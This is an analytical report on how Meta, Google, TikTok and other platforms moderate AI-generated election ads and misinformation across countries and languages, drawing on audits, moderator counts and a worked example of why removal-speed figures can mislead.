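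AI-generated advertisements did run on Facebook around Hungary's April 2026 election. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) followed a page that promoted five AI-generated videos through 121 advertisements in 50 days. Meta removed individual advertisements within a day on average, but in 96% of cases the page's operators had put the same video back by the next day. At one point, 17 advertisements for one video were running.

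This is a problem for any measure based on how quickly each item is removed. An audit would show that the platform removed advertisements within a day, and f for each one might look respectable. But the people who paid for the videos kept them in front of voters almost continuously for seven weeks. The researchers saw no sign that Meta compared new advertisements with the ones it had just removed, although it could have.

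Google did worse than Meta. The Hungarian researchers reported 15 advertisements with much the same content as ones Meta had already removed, and Google removed none and sent no written reply. TikTok quickly closed a report on a network of 105 suspicious accounts, saying it had found no violations. It gave no explanation, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the report properly. Meta and Google have the same home state and handled nearly the same material under the same European law, so something else must explain their different responses.

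### Languages and market size

The clearest evidence on language comes from a 2022 test in the United States, in which Facebook approved 20% of the false advertisements in English and 50% of those in Spanish, according to The Media Leader's *TikTok and Facebook 'fail to detect election misinformation ads'*. The owner, country, election and law were the same for both languages. Such tests use few advertisements, so a few different decisions could have closed the gap, but the Facebook study by Edelson and her colleagues similarly found lower removal rates for Russian and Ukrainian posts.

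After the British test, Global Witness concluded that platforms enforced their policies more in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America. In another of its tests, in South Africa in 2023, X approved 38 of 40 advertisements containing violent hate speech against foreigners. Population cannot fully explain the difference in enforcement, because Brazil has over 200 million people and is a large internet market. Income per user is lower there, and until recently American and European politicians could embarrass the companies more easily than Brazilian ones could.

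In the EU, platforms must report how many moderators they have for each official language. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators there in the first half of 2024, with none dedicated to Maltese. TikTok had also reduced its number of English, French and German moderators while adding staff who were not assigned to a language. Many moderation decisions, such as recognising nudity or a weapon, don't require knowing the local language, but deciding whether a minister really said something in Maltese does.

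By the first half of 2026, the number of moderators had fallen 41% to 3,738, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). That left one moderator for about 50,000 users. The European Commission's list of cases gives a lower figure of 135.9 million users, which is probably an older count. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1% of them automatically.

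The published averages do not show whether the cuts slowed removals, because they do not separate that effect from changes in what people posted. They also do not show smaller markets faring worse. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 93.8% of violating videos in Kenya within 24 hours, compared with 92.7% worldwide, and the figure for South Africa in the first quarter was 94.9% (IT-Online, 2026).

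These speeds are weak evidence of moderation quality. Suppose that people post 100 rule-breaking videos in English and 100 in Swahili. TikTok finds 80 of the English ones and removes 74 of those (92.5%) within a day. It finds only 20 of the Swahili ones but removes 19 of those (95%) within a day.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking videos | 100 | 100 |
| Removed | 80 | 20 |
| Removed within a day | 74 | 19 |
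| Share TikTok would report | 92.5% | 95% |
| Still up after a day | 26 | 81 |

The language with far worse moderation has the better reported speed. To detect this, outsiders would need to estimate how much TikTok missed, for example by having Swahili speakers check a random sample of videos that are still up. Google samples YouTube views in roughly this way, so the method is practical for companies.

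### Whether ownership, law or capacity fits best

A platform's home country is the weakest explanation for these differences. TikTok does not do consistently worse than its American rivals, as it should if Chinese ownership made a platform lax towards fakes in general. The American companies also differ from one another at least as much as they differ from TikTok. Instagram labelled a fifth as many uploads as LinkedIn, and Google ignored advertisements in Hungary that Meta had removed.

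Moderation capacity explains more. It is consistent with the gap between English and Spanish, and with the long delays before anyone notices illegal content. But capacity depends partly on how much platforms choose to spend. YouTube could already stop false election advertisements in 2022, and its failure to do so in Brazil reflected its priorities.

Laws have the strongest effect when they give a platform a specific task and a penalty for each failure. Taiwan's fines for every unverified scam advertisement changed Meta's behaviour quickly. General duties have worked less well. The DSA was fully in force when TikTok approved the 16 Irish advertisements. Brazil's electoral court had required platforms to remove election falsehoods since 2022, under threat of fines and suspension, but four years later Facebook still approved more than half of Amnesty's advertisements, down from 100% in 2022.

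On this evidence, laws backed by financial penalties best fit the differences in moderation, followed by moderation capacity and then the owner's nationality. Confidence in that order should be moderate because several of the tests submitted fewer than 20 items to each platform.

The comparisons also don't test the possibility most relevant to ownership, that a platform treats a few sensitive subjects differently and everything else normally. Truong and colleagues sorted items by legal category, and Indicator sorted them by the tool that made them. Global Witness's advertisements mostly contained false information about how to vote, which serves no particular government's interests. The April 2026 audit of reach on TikTok compared political sides, but only on one platform and not on subjects sensitive to China.

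Researchers could detect such treatment by uploading matched pairs of harmless AI-generated videos, one flattering Beijing and the other mocking it. The test would not be expensive. Fifty pairs on five platforms would require 500 posts, and Indicator published 516 in three weeks.
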